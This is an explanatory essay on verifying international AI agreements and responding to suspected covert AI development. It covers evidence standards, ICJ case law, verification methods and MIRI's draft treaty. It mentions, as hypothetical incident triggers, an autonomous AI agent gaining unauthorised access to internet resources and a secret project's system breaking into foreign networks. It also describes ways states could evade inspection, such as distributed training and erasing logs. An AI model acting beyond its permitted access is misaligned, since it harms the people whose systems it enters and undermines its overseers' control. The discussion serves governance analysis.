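# Covert AI Development: Verifying Compliance and Enforcing International Norms Without Proof

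## What covert AI development is and why proof of it is scarce

Covert AI development is AI training, AI research, or stockpiling of AI chips that a state or company hides because a norm or international agreement forbids it. The term mostly refers to a situation that has not arisen yet, in which governments agree not to do some dangerous kind of AI work, one of them continues in secret, and the others have to decide how to respond. Verification, which means gathering and assessing information to decide whether a party is keeping its commitments, would give the other governments some evidence, but seldom enough for a court to call it proof.

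An invented case shows the difference. Under a treaty, states keep registers of their AI chips, and inspectors compare the registers with sales records. In one country, the inspectors cannot account for 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning AI chips with the combined computing capacity of 10,000 NVIDIA H100s. Analysts abroad then notice that an industrial park there seems to draw about 14 megawatts more than its known factories need. A few weeks later, an engineer leaves the country and tells a foreign intelligence service that his former employer trains large models in a hall on that site.

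Any one of these reports is only grounds for suspicion. Missing chips may have broken, been resold or been lost through bad bookkeeping. A bitcoin mine would explain the power load. Defectors sometimes tell their hosts what they think the hosts want to hear. But the three reports fit together. With their servers and cooling, 10,000 such chips would draw very roughly 14 megawatts, and the engineer named the park before anyone showed him the power figures. Analysts might now judge a hidden data centre likely. They have assessed evidence, which is information from several incomplete sources that supports a judgement of probability but falls short of legal proof. An assessed breach is a violation that they conclude is likely but that no court or agreed finding has established. Proof would require something like a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site, made at another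 party's request) in which inspectors find the missing serial numbers on the racks and the forbidden training run in the logs.

The agreement between the reports could also mislead the analysts. If the engineer had read about the missing chips in a newspaper and built his story around them, the analysts would be counting one piece of evidence twice. They could then make a false accusation, a finding of breach against a party that complied. But if they dismissed all evidence that had an innocent explanation, they would risk a missed breach, a real violation that nobody detects or that everybody explains away. The right balance between these two risks depends on the standard of proof, which is how convincing evidence must be before a decision-maker may treat a fact as established.

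### The norms that exist in December 2026

No binding international ban on dangerous AI development appears to be in force, so a state cannot yet breach one. The bans that campaigners propose mostly concern superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which makes official American statements easy to misread.) The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese laboratory that evaded those export rules would break American law without breaking any commitment China has made.

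The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have some political understandings on AI, most of them a few months old. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalls. Donald Trump and Xi, meeting in Beijing in May 2026, discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the dialogue and said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Four days later China's commerce ministry confirmed that a first session had taken place within the regular trade consultations, according to Global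 Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After the leaders' summit that week, the White House said the dialogue would meet again by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agreed to set up the incident notification system.

The channel is for emergencies. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at a consultancy, told VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. As of 17 November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks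 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier hotlines between the two countries have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as The Straits Times notes.

None of this amounts to verification or enforcement. Such a channel relies on voluntary disclosure, and a government hiding a project will not disclose it. The one exception might be an accident. If a system from a secret project broke into foreign networks, its owners would have to weigh warning other countries against exposing the project.

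It is not publicly clear whether the promised November round took place, and no outcome is publicly known. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed a session for the 27th. In December the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear, and that Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. They could still have met on the 27th even if they did not meet at the summit.

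The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and two announcements followed. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, none of the written statements released after the talks contained this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump said he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further detail on what the guardrails would contain, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply.

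So for now, the question of how to respond to a covert project is about agreements that states might make later. It still matters early, because the answer affects which agreements are worth signing. A state has little reason to accept limits on its own AI development if it expects to catch others cheating but never be able to act on it.

### Three kinds of breach

How much evidence a violator leaves depends a good deal on which rule it breaks. The invented case involves the most physical kind of breach, a hidden data centre, where undeclared chips (chips missing from the registers that inspectors receive) run at an unreported site. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimate that the largest models of the time required tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips and hundreds of millions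 of dollars, with a matching footprint in energy and floor space. Other states can look for that footprint without permission, using national technical means (their own remote collection, such as satellites and signals interception). But Harack and colleagues also assume, as a deliberately pessimistic premise, that developers can spread a training run over many sites with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, a careful violator would avoid building one large data centre and use several small, inconspicuous ones.

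A state can also break the rules with chips that it has declared. Suppose an agreement caps the size of training runs, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) each run uses. The inspectors know the building and have counted the chips, but they do not know what the chips are computing. A training run above the cap and the lawful day-to-day running of an existing model can happen in the same hall, on the same hardware, and use broadly similar amounts of electricity. Satellites are not much help, and Harack and colleagues conclude that states have no reliable way to learn the details of one another's computations from outside. Even an inspector who could see each job separately would have to work out whether jobs in different data centres, months apart, contributed to the same forbidden model.

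Some forbidden research needs few chips. A small team might test a banned training method, or modify a model that someone else has already released. Harack and colleagues estimate that modifying a released model can cost only thousands of dollars on widely available consumer hardware, and they regard small models as much harder to govern than large ones. Such work produces no noticeable power load and no gap in the register, so the remaining evidence has to come from the people involved, and perhaps from their notes and messages.

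The boundary between the first kind of breach and the last can move. As researchers find more efficient algorithms, a given capability takes less computing power, and work that once needed a large data centre can eventually be done in an office. A treaty that is enforceable against hidden data centres in its first year may therefore be much less enforceable by its fifth.

The wording of an agreement also affects whether compliance can be verified. Harack and colleagues exclude agreements solely about beliefs or intentions from their study because compliance with them produces nothing that another state could observe, even in principle. A ban on "work towards superintelligence" comes close to being such an agreement if the same experiment is allowed or forbidden depending on what the team hopes to do next. A ban on training runs above a stated size avoids this problem but misses small experiments.

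### Why absence is so hard to show

Harack and colleagues list an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the main difficulties of verifying AI agreements. Finding one hidden data centre is enough to show that one exists, but showing that none exists requires searching everywhere one could be, thoroughly enough that it could not have been missed.

A little arithmetic makes the asymmetry concrete. Suppose a state puts the chance that its rival has a hidden data centre at 20 per cent. It then carries out a search that would find such a site, if there were one, 80 per cent of the time. The search finds nothing. By Bayes' rule the probability that a site exists is now

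$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.2}{0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.8 \times 1} \approx 0.048,$$

or a little under 5 per cent. A search with a 95 per cent detection rate would have brought it down to about 1.2 per cent. No search with a detection rate below 100 per cent brings it to zero. (And the detection rate is itself a guess. Nobody can count the sites that past searches missed.) If the search does turn up a data centre full of unregistered chips, by contrast, the argument about whether it exists is over that afternoon.

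An innocent state cannot clear its name completely, however much it opens up, and a state that suspects it can always say that it needs to look further, and will sometimes be right. George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, conceded this to the Senate in 1988 when he defended the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles: "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He still thought the treaty's layers of procedures were good enough.

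A negative claim is easier to prove when its scope is limited. A state could in principle prove, chip by chip, that 50,000 registered chips ran nothing forbidden last year, because the machines and their locations are known. Proving that it has no other chips is harder because that claim covers the whole country, and possibly the territory of friendly states.

### Why states refuse to show more

Inspectors with full access could more easily confirm whether a state is complying, but they would also learn its secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which states believe that the openness they need to demonstrate compliance makes them less secure. A data centre that could be running a forbidden training job may also be used to sort intercepted messages or plan air defences, and an inspector who can read the logs closely enough to rule out the training job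 will learn something about the other work. Companies raise the same objection about their commercial secrets.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this tension is the main obstacle to arms control generally. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to assure others that it complies, without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. For many weapons, no level of monitoring does both. They trace the problem through Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. In their account, states often fail to reach agreements that they want and that would leave everyone better off.

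A state's refusal to allow an inspection is weak evidence of a breach, because an innocent state may also have secrets to protect. Suppose, for illustration, that a guilty state would turn inspectors away from a military data centre 90 per cent of the time and an innocent one 60 per cent of the time. A refusal would then multiply the odds of guilt by 1.5, raising a 20 per cent probability of guilt to about 27 per cent. A refusal is even weaker evidence when an innocent state would have stronger reasons for secrecy.

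Harack and colleagues think that states cannot yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could do so within a few years if they made a serious effort. States would install narrow-purpose verification hardware and build a data centre, checked by both sides, to run the tests without disclosing the underlying secrets. If that works, it would greatly ease the tradeoff, at least for declared chips. But the scheme depends on cooperation. Harack and colleagues model the states involved as willing to cheat whenever they can get away with it, and such a state will not install verification hardware in a building it denies having. For hidden sites, and for research on a handful of chips, the evidence will probably remain fragmentary.

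### Probability, confidence and "high confidence"

Such fragments of evidence go to intelligence analysts, who have their own conventions for stating how sure they are. In the United States, these come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standards that the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015. Analysts have to keep two things separate. The first is the probability that something is true or will happen, and the directive assigns a range to each phrase used to express it.

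| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

The other is confidence, which describes how well supported the judgement is. It depends on how good the sources are, how many of them are independent, and how much the analysts have had to assume. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. The analysts in the invented case might call a hidden data centre likely but have low confidence in that judgement, because it depends entirely on one engineer whom they met last month. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, since readers tend to confuse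 the two.

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. The Straits Times reported that the agencies also said the Chinese government was likely aware of this. China called the accusation groundless. No agreement between the two countries forbids the practice, so it was not covert AI development in the sense used here, but evidence of covert development would take much the same form. If "likely" in that report carries its official meaning, the agencies left a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the government did not know. The two countries have no mutually accepted body that could settle the question.

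"High confidence" is not a legal standard of proof, though politicians often use it as if it were. When evidence meets a court's standard of proof, the judge may treat the fact as established, and a penalty may follow. A confidence level describes the state of an analyst's evidence, and no set consequence follows from it. The accused also hasn't had a chance to test that evidence. The agency usually keeps its sources secret, for good reasons, so nobody outside can question a defector or ask whether two reports came from the same person. High-confidence judgements can also be wrong even when analysts have followed the rules of analysis.

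Somebody therefore has to decide what an assessed breach permits, and there are three main views. The first is that no state should face penalties until its accusers have proved the violation to an impartial body. The second is that an international agency should have the authority to weigh the evidence and trigger penalties once it finds the case credible, even without proof. The third is that states should decide for themselves and be free to act on their own intelligence when they judge the danger too great to wait.

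## The case for no penalty without proof

People who hold this view would let suspicion lead to questions, consultations and inspections, but would allow sanctions or force only after an impartial body had found that a breach took place. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which is mainly about enforcing American export rules, recommends that officials follow the same order on a smaller scale, investigating when they have reason to suspect a violation and taking enforcement action if they confirm it. Work on international AI agreements does not always address this question. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, ends its analysis at detection and does not specify a response.

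The rule exists to protect states that comply. The accuser will usually be a rival, and it would benefit from a sanction that idles a competitor's data centres for six months even if the competitor did nothing wrong. An innocent state can never fully prove that it complied, so keeping to the agreement would give it little protection if suspicion were enough for a penalty.

Penalties on suspicion can also weaken the incentive to comply. In an invented example, a rule allowing them penalises 60 per cent of cheats and, because the evidence is poor, 30 per cent of honest states. Cheating then raises a state's risk of a penalty by 30 percentage points. A rule that requires proof might penalise only 35 per cent of cheats and 1 per cent of honest states, so cheating raises the risk by 34 points. The stricter rule deters slightly better, though more cheats escape. If better evidence meant that the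 looser rule penalised only 5 per cent of honest states, cheating would raise the risk by 55 points, and the looser rule would deter much better.

The people who defend the rule come from two professions, law and diplomacy, and they defend it for rather different reasons.

### How the International Court of Justice weighs evidence

The lawyers start from the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. Its statute sets no standard of proof, so lawyers have to infer one from its judgments.

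In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain accused Albania of laying the mines or, failing that, of conniving with Yugoslavia to have them laid. For the second charge, Britain relied heavily on a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the judges wrote that a charge of such exceptional gravity against a state required a degree of certainty that the evidence had not reached. The engineer in the invented case would be a similar witness.

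The judges still held Albania responsible, relying on indirect evidence. Because a state has exclusive control of its territory, the victim of a breach often cannot get direct proof, so the Court allowed victims "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts whom the Court sent to the coast reported that lookouts there would have noticed anyone laying mines. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and had a duty to warn shipping. But the judges also held that control of territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof to the accused, and that the inferences must "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

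Britain had also gathered evidence over Albania's objections. Three weeks after the explosions, its navy swept the channel and cut loose 22 mines. The Court relied on the mines as evidence but unanimously held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty.

*Oil Platforms* (2003) is closer to the situation of a state that acts on its own intelligence. In April 1988, during the Iran–Iraq war, an American frigate hit a mine in the Persian Gulf. Four days later the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms and called it self-defence. When Iran sued, the Court put the burden on the United States to show that Iran had attacked it. The Americans pointed out that other mines moored in the same area carried serial numbers matching known Iranian ones. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and did not accept the attacks as justified. Iran won no compensation, because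 the Court also found that the attacks had not breached the freedom-of-commerce clause on which Iran's claim depended. Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in a separate opinion that the Court had not said what standard of proof it was applying.

The Court was more explicit in the *Bosnia Genocide* judgment (2007). It required "fully conclusive" evidence both for charges of exceptional gravity against a state and for attributing the acts to that state. The judges found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995, but not that Serbia was responsible for the killings. They did find Serbia responsible on the lesser charge of failing to prevent the genocide and punish those involved, for which they required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

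That case also shows that the Court gives little weight to a refusal to disclose. Bosnia asked the judges to order Serbia to produce complete minutes of its Supreme Defence Council, parts of which Serbia had blacked out. The judges declined, and they did not visibly hold the redactions against Serbia. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld naval orders on grounds of secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against it from that either.

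### A grave charge against a closed country

These rulings are poorly suited to covert AI development. A court would presumably treat an accusation that a government is secretly building superintelligence as exceptionally grave, and so require fully conclusive evidence. But that evidence is inside a building, perhaps a military one, on the accused state's territory, where only that state can look. The seriousness of the charge also gives the accused more reason to refuse access.

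*Corfu Channel* gives limited support for inferring that a covert AI project exists, though lawyers who favour inference cite it. The judges in that case began with undisputed physical facts, two damaged ships and a minefield, and then inferred who must have known about them. With a covert AI project, the basic fact is itself in dispute. In the invented case, the accuser has missing chips, an unexplained 14 megawatts and one engineer, and asks the court to infer that a data centre exists. The Court gives special weight to facts that are "linked together and leading logically to a single conclusion". These facts allow other conclusions as long as a bitcoin mine could explain the power load and bad bookkeeping could explain the missing chips.

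A better option is to accuse the state of a lesser breach. The *Bosnia Genocide* judgment suggests that less serious charges require somewhat less certainty, and the drafters of an AI treaty can choose which charges exist. They could make it a separate breach to lose track of more than a stated number of chips, or to leave an inspector's question unanswered past a deadline. An accuser could prove either from documents, without seeing the hidden data center. States can also agree to reverse the burden of proof, so that the owner must account for missing chips and the accuser doesn't have to find them. These rules would make proof much easier to obtain, but a finding that a state mislaid 10,000 chips justifies a penalty only for mislaying chips. It doesn't establish that anybody trained a forbidden model, and a state that expects to gain a great deal from the model may willingly accept the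 smaller penalty.

Lawyers add that a state faces the same problem if it skips the court. International law allows a state to respond to a breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, but the state bears the risk that its accusation turns out to be false.

### Asking before accusing

Diplomats worry less about whether a finding would hold up in court than about what two nuclear-armed rivals do in the days after one suspects the other. Their main tool is the confidence-building measure, a voluntary and non-binding step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, that makes one state's behaviour clearer to another. A Washington think tank explored such measures for military AI well before the current round of talks (CNAS, 2021).

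Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that confidence-building measures are the realistic option for the United States and China. Her essay, published in the national-security magazine War on the Rocks on 6 November, starts from doubts about arms control for AI. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the great powers show little interest in new agreements. AI has so many civilian uses that cheating would be hard to detect. Governments also don't know how much military advantage AI will bring, which makes them reluctant to accept limits.

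Confidence-building measures require much less of governments, and rivals have used them before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add risk reduction centres, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended their work to cyber crises. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

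Lonergan is concerned with accidental war, but her argument extends fairly easily to covert projects, because in either case the intelligence that starts a crisis may be wrong. She recalls that in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China. If a similar report named a secret data centre, a call to Beijing would do little harm, but sanctions would punish a country for an AI's mistake.

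She acknowledges that these measures often lack verification and enforcement, probably won't deter aggression, and are easy for a government to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. But when states have agreed on what normal behaviour looks like, a departure from it can give early warning.

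Ukraine's experience with the Vienna Document shows that such a warning can come quickly and still give a state no way to stop an attack. The document lets a state ask another to explain unusual military activity and requires a reply within 48 hours. In February 2022 Ukraine asked Russia about the troops near its border. Russia's failure to reply warned Ukraine within two days, but Russia still invaded on the 24th.

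Current proposals for AI follow the same pattern. Those from Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University include red lines around nuclear command systems, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* includes consultation and review after an incident, which comes closest to a clarification procedure. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* is more modest. It argues against treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and regards even a mechanism for defining red lines as more than the next phase can reasonably deliver.

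The weakness of the diplomats' approach is that it depends on the other side responding. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line built for such emergencies, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who favours talks, describes the incident in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*. He also recalls the 2015 agreement in which the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking to help their companies. He says it was unenforceable because a violation depended on intent, and neither government trusted the other to judge that. A ban on "work towards superintelligence" would have the same problem.

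### Claims that outsiders could check

Even when a government answers an accusation, its accuser needs a way to check whether the answer is true. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how Washington and Beijing might do this. It aims to turn broad governance goals into concrete claims that can be checked, and discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The abstract takes no position on penalties, and people on every side of that dispute could use these methods.

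Oversight-based verification relies on people with access. A developer might claim, for example, that it tested a model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and that the model scored below the agreed level. Independent auditors would read the test records, question the staff and perhaps repeat the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous verification meant to withstand deception. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that a developer's own report is no substitute for independent verification.

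Auditors still have to interpret what they find, which is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, only one of which the 1987 missile treaty banned. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring physical differences between their warheads. No instrument provides a comparable measurement of whether an AI system is dangerous, so two honest auditors may disagree.

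Proof-based verification replaces some of this judgement with mathematics. Suppose a developer claims that the model running on its servers is the one the auditors tested. At the time of the test, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Later, an outsider picks one of the model's answers, and the developer supplies a proof that weights with that fingerprint produced it. The outsider can check the proof without seeing the weights. An article in Lawfare describes the general technique, in which one party runs agreed code on private data and shows another that the result is valid. The idea also has support in China, where Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a centre at Tsinghua University, argues for records that reveal tampering and for cryptographic proofs that give away nothing about weights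 or data. For large models, though, a full proof generally takes far more computing than producing the answer.

Infrastructure-based verification uses the chips and the equipment around them. A state might claim: "These 5,000 chips are in our declared data centre." *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* includes a way to test this by measuring delay. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after $t$ milliseconds, the distance $d$ between chip and server is at most

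$$d \le \frac{200\,t}{2}\ \text{km}.$$

If a chip replies within one millisecond, it is no more than 100 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a distant chip cannot appear to be nearby.

All these methods test what a state says about things it admits to having, so they don't help with a data centre that it denies. A formal question can prompt the state to make a claim that can be tested. Suppose the accused state in the invented case replies that the 14 megawatts feed a bitcoin mine. A visitor could check that in an afternoon, because mining machines look nothing like AI servers. If the hall is full of AI servers, the accuser has its proof. A cover story can therefore be more dangerous to a guilty state than silence, so the accuser has a practical reason to ask before punishing.

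### Whether proof would come too late

Critics' main objection to this view is that a state that waits for proof may not act until the project has succeeded. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". By then, copies may be on servers nobody knows about, and a court order cannot remove them.

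If proof means a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the objection is overwhelming. *Corfu Channel* took two and a half years from the explosions to the finding against Albania, *Oil Platforms* eleven years from Iran's application and *Bosnia Genocide* almost fourteen. A large training run takes months. Ten thousand H100s, each doing about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second, would complete a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP in

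$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{4} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or roughly 290 days. With ten times as many chips it would take about a month.

David Sacks, an adviser to Donald Trump, said in September 2026 that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was arguing against an agreement, but if he is right about verification, requiring proof before any penalty would in practice rule out penalties altogether.

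Defenders of the rule reply that proof does not require a full trial, and that compulsory clarification can be fast. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had such a procedure on paper since 1997. A member that receives a formal query must answer within ten days. If another member requests a challenge inspection and the organisation's council does not vote to stop it, the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. It must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival, and they then have up to 84 hours to work. With the minimum notice, the process from notice to the end of the inspection takes at most 204 hours, or eight and a half days. A similar procedure for AI, started in the second month of a 290-day training run, would finish long before the run ended.

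A court can also move quickly when it only has to freeze a situation. The International Court of Justice may order provisional measures while a case is pending if the rights at stake are plausible and irreparable harm is imminent, a much lower standard than proof. Ukraine applied to the Court on 26 February 2022, and on 16 March the judges ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia ignored the order. The equivalent for AI would be an order to pause a suspected training run. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so an AI treaty would need its own clause sending disputes there.

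Daley wants a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. In his model agreement, a jointly run secretariat requests access when the evidence suggests a violation, and the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences will be. The rule of no penalty without proof allows enhanced inspection before a finding, but suspending market access is a penalty, so it would have to wait for one.

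If an accused state can refuse inspection without penalty, a guilty one will refuse. Defenders of the rule can support a penalty for refusal and still say they have kept the rule, because everyone can see the refusal and it proves that the state broke its duty to let inspectors in. I think this is the best form of their position. However, an innocent state protecting real military secrets in the building would face the same penalty as a guilty one. Managed access, in which the host may cover equipment or restrict where inspectors go, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

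Fast inspections also work better against some breaches than others. The 10,000 chips would fill about 1,250 servers, each weighing well over 100 kilograms, and nobody could remove that many from a hall overnight. But an operator can erase logs and load harmless work in much less than 12 hours. An inspector standing next to a running computer learns essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Inspectors who arrive quickly could therefore prove that undeclared chips exist without finding out what they had been computing. If a small team were testing a banned method on a few machines, inspectors might not know which building to visit.

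States would also have to agree to the procedure. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States was asking for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. Even if states agree to a procedure, they may not use it. In almost three decades, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention appears to have requested a challenge inspection.

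## The case for an international agency that acts on credible evidence

Supporters of an international agency accept that proof may come too late, but they don't want each government to judge its own suspicions alone. Under their plan, states would bring evidence to a standing body, which could order an inspection within days and impose penalties once it found the case credible. The most detailed version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence.

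MIRI's plan exists in two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The drafters say that they are not well versed in international law and that their numbers are guesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is longer and adds replies to objections, a plan for introducing the agreement in stages and an appendix on finding existing chips. Many of the articles match almost word for word, and the main difference between the versions is who makes the decisions.

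Both texts assume that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every state, so a government that believed this might attack another country to stop one from being built. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the agreement as a way to avoid that war by giving governments other options to try first, such as inspections, dispute settlement and sanctions. Readers who doubt the danger will find the rest of the plan hard to justify. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds that the book offers far less argument for two other claims the plan needs: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that states must enact it now.

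### What the drafts forbid

Both texts ban any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. That is about a third of the compute used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 in 2024, and a hundredth of the run in the previous section's example. For further training of existing models, the limit is $10^{23}$ FLOP. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP need permission. Under the draft treaty, a run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, whereas Scher and colleagues require written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site.

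Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) must be kept in a declared and monitored building. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach $10^{24}$, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could break the main limit only very slowly. Both texts also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would make small runs more dangerous.

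Such a low limit makes a breach quick for anyone with a large hidden data centre. At the speed assumed earlier, the 10,000 missing chips in the invented case would reach it in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{4} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{5}\ \text{seconds},$$

or just under three days. A run of that size would be far smaller than the largest that companies already carry out, so crossing the line would not in itself mean that superintelligence was close. But any procedure that takes a week will usually start too late to prevent the first breach. It can only stop the project from going further.

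To avoid arguments about intent, the drafts require everyone to presume that AI development aims at superintelligence if it exceeds the training limits without authorisation. An accuser then has to show how large a training run was, but not what it was for. This is harsh on a company that trains a weather model with $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP without applying for authorisation. The company would be treated as seeking superintelligence, and the article gives it no way to rebut the presumption.

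The presumption also covers only breaches of the training limits, and hiding chips breaches a different article. In the invented case, the missing chips and the 14 megawatts point to an undeclared data centre. Only the engineer says that anyone trained a large model there, so the accuser could not use the presumption without his account.

### One accusation, step by step

Suppose the accuser takes its three reports to the International Superintelligence Agency, which the draft treaty would create. The accuser notifies the accused state and copies in the agency's director-general and Executive Council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself, half what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues keep the draft's deadlines. They chose five days because digital work moves quickly, and they think even that may be too long.

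The accused replies that the power feeds a bitcoin mine. If the accuser doesn't believe this, it can ask for a challenge inspection, which requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" and the votes of a majority of the council, or eight of its 15 members. Five of the members are the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other parties help elect the remaining ten for two-year terms. If the council approves the inspection, the accused must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search the people and vehicles that leave.

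The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors. The agency keeps lists of acceptable people, presumably to prevent disputes over names from using up the 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council raises the limit. Twenty is more than enough if analysts have identified a specific building, but if they had only narrowed the search to 60 industrial parks, visiting them all would take three years.

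If the council decides that the state broke the treaty, it can order extra monitoring, restrict the country's AI work, make it give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective action", the draft's term for sabotage, seizure or force used to stop a forbidden project. The council does not have to inspect first, and the draft sets no standard of proof for its decision. The decision may not need eight votes. Ten members make a quorum, and decisions other than inspections and the appointment or recall of the director-general generally need "a majority". If that means a majority of those present, six states, fewer than it takes to send inspectors, could order a country to hand over its chips.

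Under the November 2025 text, the same accusation could stop at the request for an inspection. Scher and colleagues replace the 15-member council with one that can act only by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China. Either country could therefore veto an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had broken the agreement. MIRI describes the council as a possible "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It might be neutral if the accused were Brazil or France, but not in a dispute between its own two members.

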